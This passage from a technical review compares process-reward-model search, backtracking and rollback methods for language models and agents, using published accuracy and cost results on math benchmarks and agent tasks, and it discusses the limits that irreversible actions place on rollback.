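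In Liu and colleagues' tests, searches with equal budgets also did not always use the same amount of computation. With the same generator and N, search guided by one RLHFlow PRM used nearly twice as many tokens as search guided by the other. The first PRM's training solutions averaged 333 tokens and the second's 237, and Liu and colleagues suspect that each PRM gives higher scores to solutions close to the length it was trained on. In one case, the second PRM gave high scores to short answers that were wrong.

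The rule for choosing the final answer can matter as much as the search. With Skywork's 7B PRM, choosing the highest-scoring solution gave 83.0% to 85.8% on MATH-500, depending on how the step scores were combined, while a majority vote gave 86.8%. With the Qwen team's 7B PRM, all the rules came within 0.4 points of one another. If a paper changes both the search and the final rule, readers can't tell how much of the gain came from each.

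### Reasoning State Propagation

A newer PRM does better in beam search, and its results allow a rough comparison with best-of-N. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* starts from the observation that later steps can correct an earlier mistake. Most PRMs treat everything after the first error as wrong or don't train on it at all. This PRM instead estimates two probabilities for each step. The break probability α is the chance that the step introduces an error into sound reasoning, and the repair probability β is the chance that it resolves an earlier error. If p is the probability that the prefix has no unresolved error, each step updates it as follows, starting from p = 1:

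new p = p × (1 − α) + (1 − p) × β

In one example from the paper, a generator has to remove the square root from the denominator of 7/√75. It correctly reaches 7√75/75, with p = 0.987. Step 4 proposes canceling a common factor of 7, which doesn't exist, and repeats the same fraction. The PRM gives this step α = 0.600 and β = 0.358, so p falls to 0.987 × 0.400 + 0.013 × 0.358, or about 0.40. Step 5 correctly simplifies √75, with α = 0.018 and β = 0.682, and p rises to 0.80. A trigger with a threshold of 0.5 would have rejected step 4, even though the solution went on to reach the right answer.

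Because the formula links each step to the one before it, the PRM can learn from both step labels and final-result labels. It learned from a fifth of the human step labels in PRM800K and from three times as many solutions labeled only for the final result. Final-result labels are much cheaper, and they train the PRM on earlier steps through the chain of updates.

The paper's 5.6-point gain in beam search is over the Qwen team's PRM in the same search, not over best-of-N. A separate experiment tested best-of-N selection by last score with the same generator, Qwen3-1.7B, on the same 500 MATH problems. The next table combines the two sets of results. Beam search kept four prefixes and sampled 4, 8 or 12 continuations from each, so it scored 16, 32 or 48 candidates per step. The best-of-N figures are averages over N = 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128. A single solution was right 65.8% of the time.

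| Verifier | Best-of-N | Beam, 16 candidates | Beam, 32 | Beam, 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning State Propagation, 4B | 78.3% | 76.0% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Qwen team's PRM, 7B | 79.9% | 74.8% | 74.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on final results only, 4B | 77.9% | 73.1% | 75.2% | 74.9% |
| Trained on human step labels only, 4B | 76.0% | 62.3% | 59.8% | 61.4% |

The paper reports no token counts and does not match computation exactly, so small differences are not meaningful. A gap of 1.5 points is seven or eight problems. Only the new PRM brought beam search level with best-of-N or slightly above it. The other three verifiers did worse in beam search than in best-of-N at every width. The PRM trained only on human step labels raised accuracy by 10 points when it chose among finished solutions, but accuracy fell below that of a single sample when it chose every step.

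Differences between verifiers therefore affect accuracy more in step-level search than in best-of-N selection. When the researchers trained their own PRM without final-result labels, its best-of-N accuracy, averaged over six generators, fell by 2.4 points, while its beam-search accuracy, averaged over MATH500 and Gaokao, fell by 12.5 points. Setting the repair probability to zero lowered best-of-N accuracy by 0.8 points and beam-search accuracy by 3.3.

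The last two rows of the table also bear on what a step score should mean. The verifier trained on final results learns to predict whether the generator will succeed, so its scores estimate value. It scored only 37.6 on ProcessBench, while the verifier trained on human labels scored 56.6. But in beam search, the verifier trained on final results was 11 to 15 points better. Predicting success mattered more in guiding this search than finding the first error, as the argument for value scores would suggest. Liu and colleagues found that search accuracy rose with a PRM's ability to find errors, but their PRMs also differed in size, training data and base model. The new PRM, which learned from both kinds of label, did best in beam search and beat both of these verifiers on ProcessBench.

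### Generators that already revise their work

Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 learn to check their work and change course within a single long solution, so an outside trigger for backtracking helps them less. Suppose a generator reaches the right answer 90% of the time from a sound prefix and repairs a mistake 60% of the time. If it continues from a mistake, it succeeds 54% of the time, so backtracking to a sound prefix adds 36 percentage points. For a generator that never repairs mistakes, backtracking adds the full 90 points. False alarms do the same harm in both cases, so the trigger has to be more accurate to be worth using on the generator that repairs its mistakes.

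Liu and colleagues applied their methods to R1-Qwen-7B, the Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs.

| Generator and method | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, single solution | 76.8% | 13.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, best method, 72B PRM | 91.0% | 36.7% |
| R1-Qwen-7B, single solution | 92.4% | 63.3% |
| R1-Qwen-7B, best method | 95.2% | 83.3% |

The outside methods still improved the reasoning model's accuracy, by 2.8 points on MATH-500, where there was little room to improve, and by 20 points on AIME, or six of 30 problems. But the baseline is a single solution, so the gain may come entirely from sampling several. The second and third rows compare the two ways of improving an ordinary 7B model. Outside selection nearly matched training on a reasoning model's outputs on MATH-500, but on AIME it solved 11 problems while the trained model solved 19.

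Park and colleagues' calibrated scores reduced computation for R1-Qwen-7B without improving accuracy, but they determined only how many complete solutions the model generated, and nothing interrupted it partway through a solution.

The best-of-N experiments in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* include a newer model of this kind, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, and show what can go wrong when a PRM has learned to treat a first error as final.

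| Verifier | Accuracy on MATH500 |
|---|---|
| None, single solution | 51.6% |
| Trained on human step labels only | 46.0% |
| Qwen team's PRM | 61.0% |
| Trained on final results only | 62.4% |
| Reasoning State Propagation | 63.3% |

Choosing solutions with the PRM trained on human labels made this generator less accurate than taking a single sample, though it improved the other five generators in the experiment. Labelling in PRM800K stops at the first wrong step, so that PRM was never trained on solutions that recover from a mistake. It may score a solution that corrects its mistake lower than one that leaves a subtle mistake uncorrected. If the PRM misjudges these solutions even when it scores them in full, using its scores to trigger backtracking would probably interrupt many of them before the correction. The accuracies in this experiment are suspiciously low, since the older R1-Qwen-7B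 solved 92.4% of the same benchmark in Liu and colleagues' test. A limit on answer length that cut off long solutions could explain this.

Neither paper compares step-level search with best-of-N on a generator of this kind. Their results show that choosing among several solutions still helps such models, but not whether an outside trigger for backtracking helps further.

### What separates the gains from the null results

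The table lists the comparisons by baseline. Gains are in percentage points, and a minus sign means that the search did worse.

| Study | Generator | Verifier | Baseline | Gain from search | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cinquin and colleagues, beam search | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen 7B PRM | Best-of-8, last score | −0.8 to −0.9 | 2.5 to 2.6 times the tokens |
| Cinquin and colleagues, tree search | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen 7B PRM | Best-of-8, last score | −1.5 | 10.9 times the tokens |
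| Cinquin and colleagues, adaptive resampling | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen 7B PRM | Best-of-8, last score | −1.3 to −2.2 | 1.1 to 1.7 times the tokens |
| Zhang and colleagues, best step of eight | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen 72B PRM | Best-of-8, 72B outcome reward model | +0.1 | About the same tokens |
| *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* | Qwen3-1.7B | Its own 4B PRM | Best-of-N, last score | −2.3 to +1.5 | 16 to 48 candidates per step, tokens not reported |
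| *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen 7B PRM | Best-of-N, last score | −4.1 to −5.9 | Same as above |
| Snell and colleagues | One base model | PRM trained on that model's solutions | Best-of-N | More than 4 times as efficient | Settings chosen for each problem |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen 72B PRM | Majority vote | +7.4 | Verifier ten times the generator's size |
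| Liu and colleagues | R1-Qwen-7B | PRM | Single solution | +2.8 on MATH-500, +20 on AIME 2024 | Many solutions instead of one |

The reported gains differ mostly because the baselines differ. The large gains are over a single solution or a majority vote, while search gains at most 1.5 points over best-of-N with a fixed method for every problem.

Search also needs problems on which best-of-N leaves room for improvement. This is why Liu and colleagues found gains for small generators and hard problems but none for a 72B model. It also fits the null result of Cinquin and colleagues, whose best-of-8 baseline already solved more than 90% of the problems in seven of the 23 sets. But a weak generator isn't enough. Qwen3-1.7B got a third of the MATH problems wrong on a single try, and beam search was still less accurate than best-of-N with most verifiers.

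Unlike choosing among finished solutions, searching step by step also requires a verifier that can predict success from an unfinished solution. In Liu and colleagues' tests, searching with the Qwen team's 7B PRM improved on best-of-N for small generators but not for Qwen2.5-Math-7B or Qwen3-1.7B, so a strong verifier didn't guarantee a gain either.

These studies tested searches that compare candidates. None tested an explicit trigger that rejects steps from a single current prefix and goes back a chosen distance, though adaptive resampling comes closest. An explicit trigger could use less compute than beam search because it generates extra steps only after a rejection, but it has no competing prefix to fall back on. To show a gain in accuracy, it would have to beat best-of-N with the same verifier and the same number of tokens, preferably on problems that the generator usually fails.

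## Going back in agents that act on an environment

When a generator writes mathematics, backtracking only has to delete text. An agent's steps can also change its environment, for example by editing a file, clicking a button or sending a message. Suppose an agent deletes a configuration file at step 6 and a verifier rejects that step. Removing step 6 from the prefix doesn't restore the file, so the generator would continue from a prefix in which the file still exists.

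A return point for an agent therefore has two parts. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) represents it as a pair (c, s), where c is the text the generator reads and s is the state of the environment. Backtracking has to return both to the same moment.

### Restoring, replaying and compensating

A program can restore the environment from a snapshot. AgentRewind records the changes to the agent's working folder before the generator chooses each action. To go back, it reverses later edits, recovers deleted files and removes new ones. It copies the earlier tool results from its log instead of running the earlier actions again. However, a snapshot covers only what the program controls. Zhuang and colleagues list network requests, calls to outside services and changes to the state of outside programs as effects that AgentRewind can't undo.

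Replaying avoids the need for snapshots by resetting the environment to its starting state and running the kept actions again in order. This works only if the environment allows a reset and responds the same way each time. If each action reproduces its original result 99% of the time, a 30-action prefix has only a 74% chance of replaying exactly. Replaying also repeats any outside effects, so an agent that emailed a customer at step 4 would send the same email each time it returned to a later step.

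A compensating action offsets a mistake with a new action, such as refunding a payment or sending a correction. It needs no control over the environment, but it seldom restores the original state. For example, a customer who receives a corrected bill has still read the wrong one. The mistake also stays in the generator's input.

### Finding the action that caused the failure

In text-only reasoning, the step a verifier rejects may not be the one that contains the mistake, and an environment makes this problem worse by carrying the mistake forward. For example, an agent downloads last year's price list, adds up an order correctly from those prices, and then finds that the total doesn't match the invoice. Redoing the sum won't remove the mismatch, because the prices are out of date.

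*FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) traces such failures after a run has ended. It looks for the decisive step, the earliest one whose correction would lead to the right result if later steps could change in response. First, a language model describes how the task should have gone, without seeing the agent's intermediate steps. FALAT then summarises the run, lists suspicious steps and labels how they relate, for instance whether a later step introduces a new error or only builds on an old one. After dropping steps that only inherit a mistake, it keeps up to three candidates and assesses whether correcting each would have made the run succeed. Finally, it compares its choice with the steps up to two positions away.

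The test data were 184 failed runs by teams of agents. People had marked the decisive step in each run, and the table shows how often each method named exactly that step.

| Method | Teams assembled by a program (126 runs) | Teams designed by hand (58 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, whole run in one prompt | 21.9% | 3.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, whole run in one prompt | 38.8% | 18.9% |
| FALAT, best result | 46.0% | 29.1% |

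Rafi and colleagues don't count how often the symptom comes after its cause, or how many steps later. They give only indirect evidence that this delay matters. When they removed the labels that separate new errors from inherited ones, FALAT's accuracy with GPT-5.4 mini fell from 42.0% to 37.3% on the program-assembled teams and from 22.2% to 18.8% on the others.

On the hand-designed teams, the best version of FALAT placed the error within five steps of its actual position in only 53.4% of runs. FALAT has an advantage over a verifier that intervenes during a run, because its input includes the whole run and the fact that the final answer was wrong.

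### The Generator-Assistant rollback framework

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Generator-Assistant Stepwise Rollback Framework for Large Language Model Agent*, use a second model, the assistant, to decide when to go back. Their method, GA-Rollback, works as follows:

1. The generator takes an action and the environment responds.
2. The assistant reviews the whole run so far. If it finds errors, it names the wrong actions and explains what is wrong with them.
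3. The program ignores this feedback if the average probability of its tokens is below 0.93, which it treats as a sign of low confidence.
4. Otherwise, the program returns to just before the earliest wrong action, up to a maximum number of steps back.
5. It resets the environment and replays the kept actions.
6. The generator chooses a new action, with the feedback and a record of past mistakes in its prompt.

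The limit in line 4 can leave a known error in place. If the assistant identifies the last seven actions as faulty and the limit is four, the first three of the seven remain until another review removes them. Li and colleagues limited how far a rollback can go because they thought a long one might lose details. They also allowed at most six rollbacks per task.

The experiments used three tasks. In Game of 24, the model has to combine four numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals 24. ALFWorld is a text simulation of household chores, and WebShop is a simulated online shop. One model played both roles. The baselines included acting without written reasoning and Reflexion, which starts the task over for a second attempt, using a written lesson from the first. The table shows success rates for Qwen2.5-14B on each task, and averages over the three tasks for all the models.

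| Method | Game of 24 | ALFWorld | WebShop | Average, Qwen2.5-14B | Average, GLM4-9B | Average, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acting only | 5.4% | 78.3% | 34.0% | 39.2% | 35.2% | 21.5% |
| Reflexion | 18.8% | 91.8% | 39.6% | 50.1% | 39.5% | 27.6% |
| GA-Rollback | 17.2% | 88.1% | 41.2% | 48.8% | 40.5% | 25.7% |
| GA-Rollback and Reflexion | 23.6% | 92.6% | 45.2% | 53.8% | 45.6% | 30.0% |

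The paper also reports 89.6% for GA-Rollback on ALFWorld, but only the 88.1% in its ablation matches the average it reports. GA-Rollback beat acting alone with all three models but beat Reflexion on average with only one. Combining GA-Rollback with Reflexion did best.

Reflexion also used far fewer tokens than GA-Rollback. On WebShop with the Qwen model, acting alone used 5,400 tokens per task, Reflexion 7,200 and GA-Rollback 34,100. GA-Rollback took 116 seconds per task, compared with 22 for acting alone.

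Li and colleagues didn't compare GA-Rollback with repeated independent attempts, but their Game of 24 results allow an estimate. In one experiment, the Qwen model solved 5.8% of the puzzles acting alone, using 9,800 tokens per puzzle, and 18.4% with GA-Rollback, using 35,400. The larger budget would allow 3.6 attempts without GA-Rollback. If these were independent, at least one would succeed 19% of the time, and a program could easily identify the correct solution. Repeated attempts at the same puzzle aren't independent, so the real figure would probably be lower. Extra attempts would have been a poor substitute for GA-Rollback with GLM4-9B, which solved none of the puzzles acting alone but 6.0% with GA-Rollback.

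The quality of the reviews mattered. With a 72-billion-parameter assistant and the same 14B generator, success rose to 19.4% on Game of 24 and 44.0% on WebShop. With a 0.5B assistant, the rates were 6.8% and 38.4%. Accepting feedback regardless of confidence cut the 14B assistant's WebShop success rate from 41.2% to 37.2%.

On ALFWorld, the assistant waits until the generator has taken six actions, because searching one cupboard after another can look like a series of mistakes. Without this wait, success fell from 88.1% to 80.6%.

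### Keeping a note after rolling back

Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, separate asking for a rollback from deciding on one. In their method, Rollback-Induced Reflection (RIR), the agent can request a rollback and give a reason, but a reviewer decides. The reviewer also inspects the run on a schedule, in case the agent doesn't notice that it is stuck. After each inspection that lets the run continue, the reviewer rates the urgency of the next one from 0 to 1, and the number of steps until then is

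4 + (1 − urgency) × 4

An urgency of 1 means another review after four steps, and an urgency of 0 means another after eight. If the reviewer approves a rollback, a selector first narrows the run to the stretch that probably caused the failure, then looks for the latest return point in that stretch where the obstacle is gone. The agent, reviewer and selector all use the same language model.

The note kept after a rollback contains the goal, facts about the environment, milestones from earlier attempts and the reasons for the last failure. It leaves out the agent's current situation, which the rollback has changed. For example, if the agent unlocks a drawer and then rolls back to before that step, the drawer is locked again, but the kitchen key still fits it.

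In one ALFWorld run, the agent had to put a soap bottle in a toilet but put a spray bottle there instead. RIR restored the environment to the point before the agent took the spray bottle. The note recorded what the agent had already seen in three cabinets, so the agent went on to search the countertop, where it found the soap bottle.

Yu and colleagues also ran tests on ScienceWorld, a text simulation of science experiments, and GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches, code and files. To go back, they replayed actions in the two simulations and restored files from snapshots in GAIA. The table shows success rates averaged over the three benchmarks. ReAct, the baseline without recovery, alternates written reasoning with actions.

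| Method | Qwen3-14B | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 39.2% | 62.9% | 71.9% |
| Reflexion | 43.9% | 58.1% | 73.5% |
| GA-Rollback | 41.0% | 47.7% | 70.0% |
| RIR | 47.0% | 69.4% | 76.5% |

RIR had the highest success rate in eight of the nine model-benchmark pairs. The exception was GAIA with Qwen3.8-27B, where Reflexion led by 2 points but could use the full 24-step limit in each of its two attempts.

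GA-Rollback helped the weakest generator but harmed the two stronger ones. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V3's score fell from 85.8% to 62.7%. Needless rollbacks may explain part of the harm, since GA-Rollback rolled back about three times per ScienceWorld task, while RIR did so about once.

The next table shows the results on 271 ScienceWorld tasks when Yu and colleagues removed or simplified parts of RIR. One percentage point is about three tasks.

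| Version | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct, no recovery | 31.4% | 70.1% |
| Full RIR | 36.7% | 79.7% |
| Agent gets the note, environment not restored | 34.0% | 75.6% |
| Environment restored, agent gets no note | 35.4% | 74.2% |
| Always return to the start | 35.8% | 71.6% |
| Return point chosen in one stage | 36.2% | 72.0% |
| Reviews only when the agent asks | 34.3% | 73.4% |
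| Agent requests and a fixed review schedule | 36.9% | 76.4% |

For the smaller model, the versions of RIR scored too close together to rank. For the larger one, the note alone provided more than half of the gain over ReAct. Restoring the environment added about 4 points when the two-stage selector chose the return point, but with simpler selection methods, restoring did worse than not restoring at all. DeepSeek-V3 showed a similar pattern, scoring 76.8% with the full method, 70.5% with the note alone and 69.4% with restoration alone.

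RIR made roughly 10 to 13 extra model calls per ScienceWorld task in these tests. The comparisons don't include running several complete attempts and choosing the best.

A note can also preserve a mistake. In another ALFWorld run, the agent had to clean a cloth and put it on a countertop. In its second action, it picked up a hand towel, which left no hand free. Every later attempt to pick something up returned "Nothing happens", and the reviewer attributed the failures to the objects. The first three rollbacks returned to a point where the agent was already holding the towel. The fourth went back to the start, but the agent picked up the towel again, and the note now included the false claim that the agent couldn't pick up the cloth. The run failed after 100 steps.

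AgentRewind lets the agent decide when to go back and how far. Zhuang and colleagues tested it on 82 engineering tasks, each with several requirements. After every submission, a program reported the first unmet requirement to the agent. GPT-5.4 solved 62.2% of the tasks by continuing after this feedback, and GPT-5.4 mini solved 33.7%. AgentRewind had the highest final success rate with both models, ahead of continuing and of restarting with notes. But the feedback was reliable, which makes it easier for an agent to recognize failure than in most real work.

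### Step-level critics during a run

A trained critic can decide when the agent should go back. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, trained a 0.6B model to predict from a partial run whether the agent would fail. Given one example from a failing run and one from a successful run, the model assigned the failing one the higher risk 94% of the time. When the predicted risk exceeded 0.6, the program undid the agent's latest action, restored the environment and let the agent try again, at most three times per task.

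The table compares success rates with and without this rollback on HotPotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, and on GAIA and ALFWorld. These results use the critic's original, uncalibrated scores.

| Generator | HotPotQA, alone | HotPotQA, rollback | GAIA, alone | GAIA, rollback | ALFWorld, alone | ALFWorld, rollback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.0% | 53.3% | 18.9% | 14.5% | 5.8% | 7.9% |
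| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 34.4% | 23.3% | 14.7% | 15.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.0% | 46.7% | 13.3% | 16.1% | 16.6% |

The critic helped only on ALFWorld, where the agents nearly always failed without it, and the gains there were small. Vasudev and colleagues explain this as a tradeoff between the failures the critic fixes and the successes it breaks, similar to the one in Tyen and colleagues' backtracking experiment. If the critic turns a share r of failures into successes and a share d of successes into failures, it helps only when the agent's failure rate without it is above d/(r + d). In a 50-task ALFWorld trial with Qwen3-8B, r was about 12% and d about 56%, so the break-even failure rate was 82%. The agent's actual failure rate was 89%, so the predicted gain was 4.5 points, and the measured gain was 4.7.

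A more accurate critic might not help much. Vasudev and colleagues estimate that even perfect failure prediction would add at most 4 to 8 points, because the agent has to recover after the interruption. Predicting that a run will fail also doesn't identify which action caused the failure, and this program always undid the latest one.

Software agents can avoid having to restore an earlier state by scoring actions before running them. *SWE-Shepherd* (Dihan, 2026) trained a PRM to score possible actions and had a GPT-5 mini agent run the highest-scoring one at each step. It tested this approach on 100 tasks from SWE-Bench Verified.

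| Method | Tasks solved | Average cost per task | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 57% | $0.029 | 15.2 |
| Agent with the PRM | 51% | $0.053 | 12.2 |
| SWE-Search, a Monte Carlo tree search | 31% | $0.274 | not reported |

The PRM shortened the runs but nearly doubled the cost and led to six fewer solved tasks. Its training labels came from rules that rewarded signs of progress, such as opening a relevant file. These rewards had little to do with success, averaging 0.489 on solved tasks and 0.482 on unsolved ones. The drop in solved tasks is small enough to be partly chance, but the result does not support this kind of guidance.

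Choosing among finished runs has produced clearer gains on the same benchmark. In *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024), an outcome reward model chose one of several complete attempts. A single attempt solved 20.6% of the tasks. Choosing from eight attempts raised that to 29.8%, and choosing from 16 raised it to 32.0%. This older and weaker agent had more room to improve, so the gains aren't directly comparable with Dihan's results. The approach suits software because each attempt can run in its own copy of the code, and only the chosen changes need to reach the real project.

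### Irreversible actions

Most of these experiments took place in simulations or folders that a program could reset. Elsewhere, a verifier may correctly identify an error too late for the agent to undo it. For example, an agent sending payment reminders to customers with overdue bills might send a faulty one before the verifier flags it.

| Step | Action | Can a program undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Export the customer accounts to a file | yes |
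| 2 | Filter the list, but keep the customers who have paid | yes |
| 3 | Write the reminder | yes |
| 4 | Email it to the 200 people on the list | no |
| 5 | Open the accounts of the recipients, which all show a balance of zero | nothing to undo |

The verifier accepts the first four steps and detects the error at step 5. The agent should return to the point before step 2. It can restore the files quickly, but 200 people have already received a false demand for payment. The rollback also removes step 4, which sent the emails, from the text the agent reads. Unless a note records those emails, the agent will write to the correct customers without apologising to the people it emailed by mistake. Yu and colleagues state the same limit for RIR, which can't retract an email by restoring a checkpoint.

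Checking before step 4 would have prevented the harm only if the check covered more than that step, because sending a well-written reminder to a list of customers looks reasonable on its own. The verifier would have had to compare the list with the original task, for instance by opening a few of the accounts. The agent only reads information in step 5, so it could have done that step before sending the reminders. It would then have found the zero balances, returned to step 2 and corrected the filter without affecting any customers.

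Checking first can also delay a correct action when the verifier raises a false alarm. Suppose 5% of such emails are wrong, and the verifier catches 80% of those but also rejects 10% of the correct ones. Let H be the harm from a wrong email and c the harm from a needless delay. Without a check before sending, the expected harm is 0.05H, and even a perfect verifier can't reduce it afterwards. With the check, the expected harm is 0.01H + 0.095c. Ignoring the verifier's own computation, the check is worthwhile if H is more than about 2.4 times c. The harm from a false demand sent to 200 people easily exceeds that threshold. The harm from a bad edit to a file that a program can restore may not, and for such edits it can be better to act first and judge the result.

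Zhuang and colleagues' tests give some reason not to check every action in advance. In one baseline, a safety model reviewed each proposed action and blocked any it judged unsafe. GPT-5.4 did markedly worse with this filter, while GPT-5.4 mini did about the same with or without it. Because the filter checked for safety instead of correctness, the result is only weak evidence about a verifier that looks for mistakes in carrying out the task.
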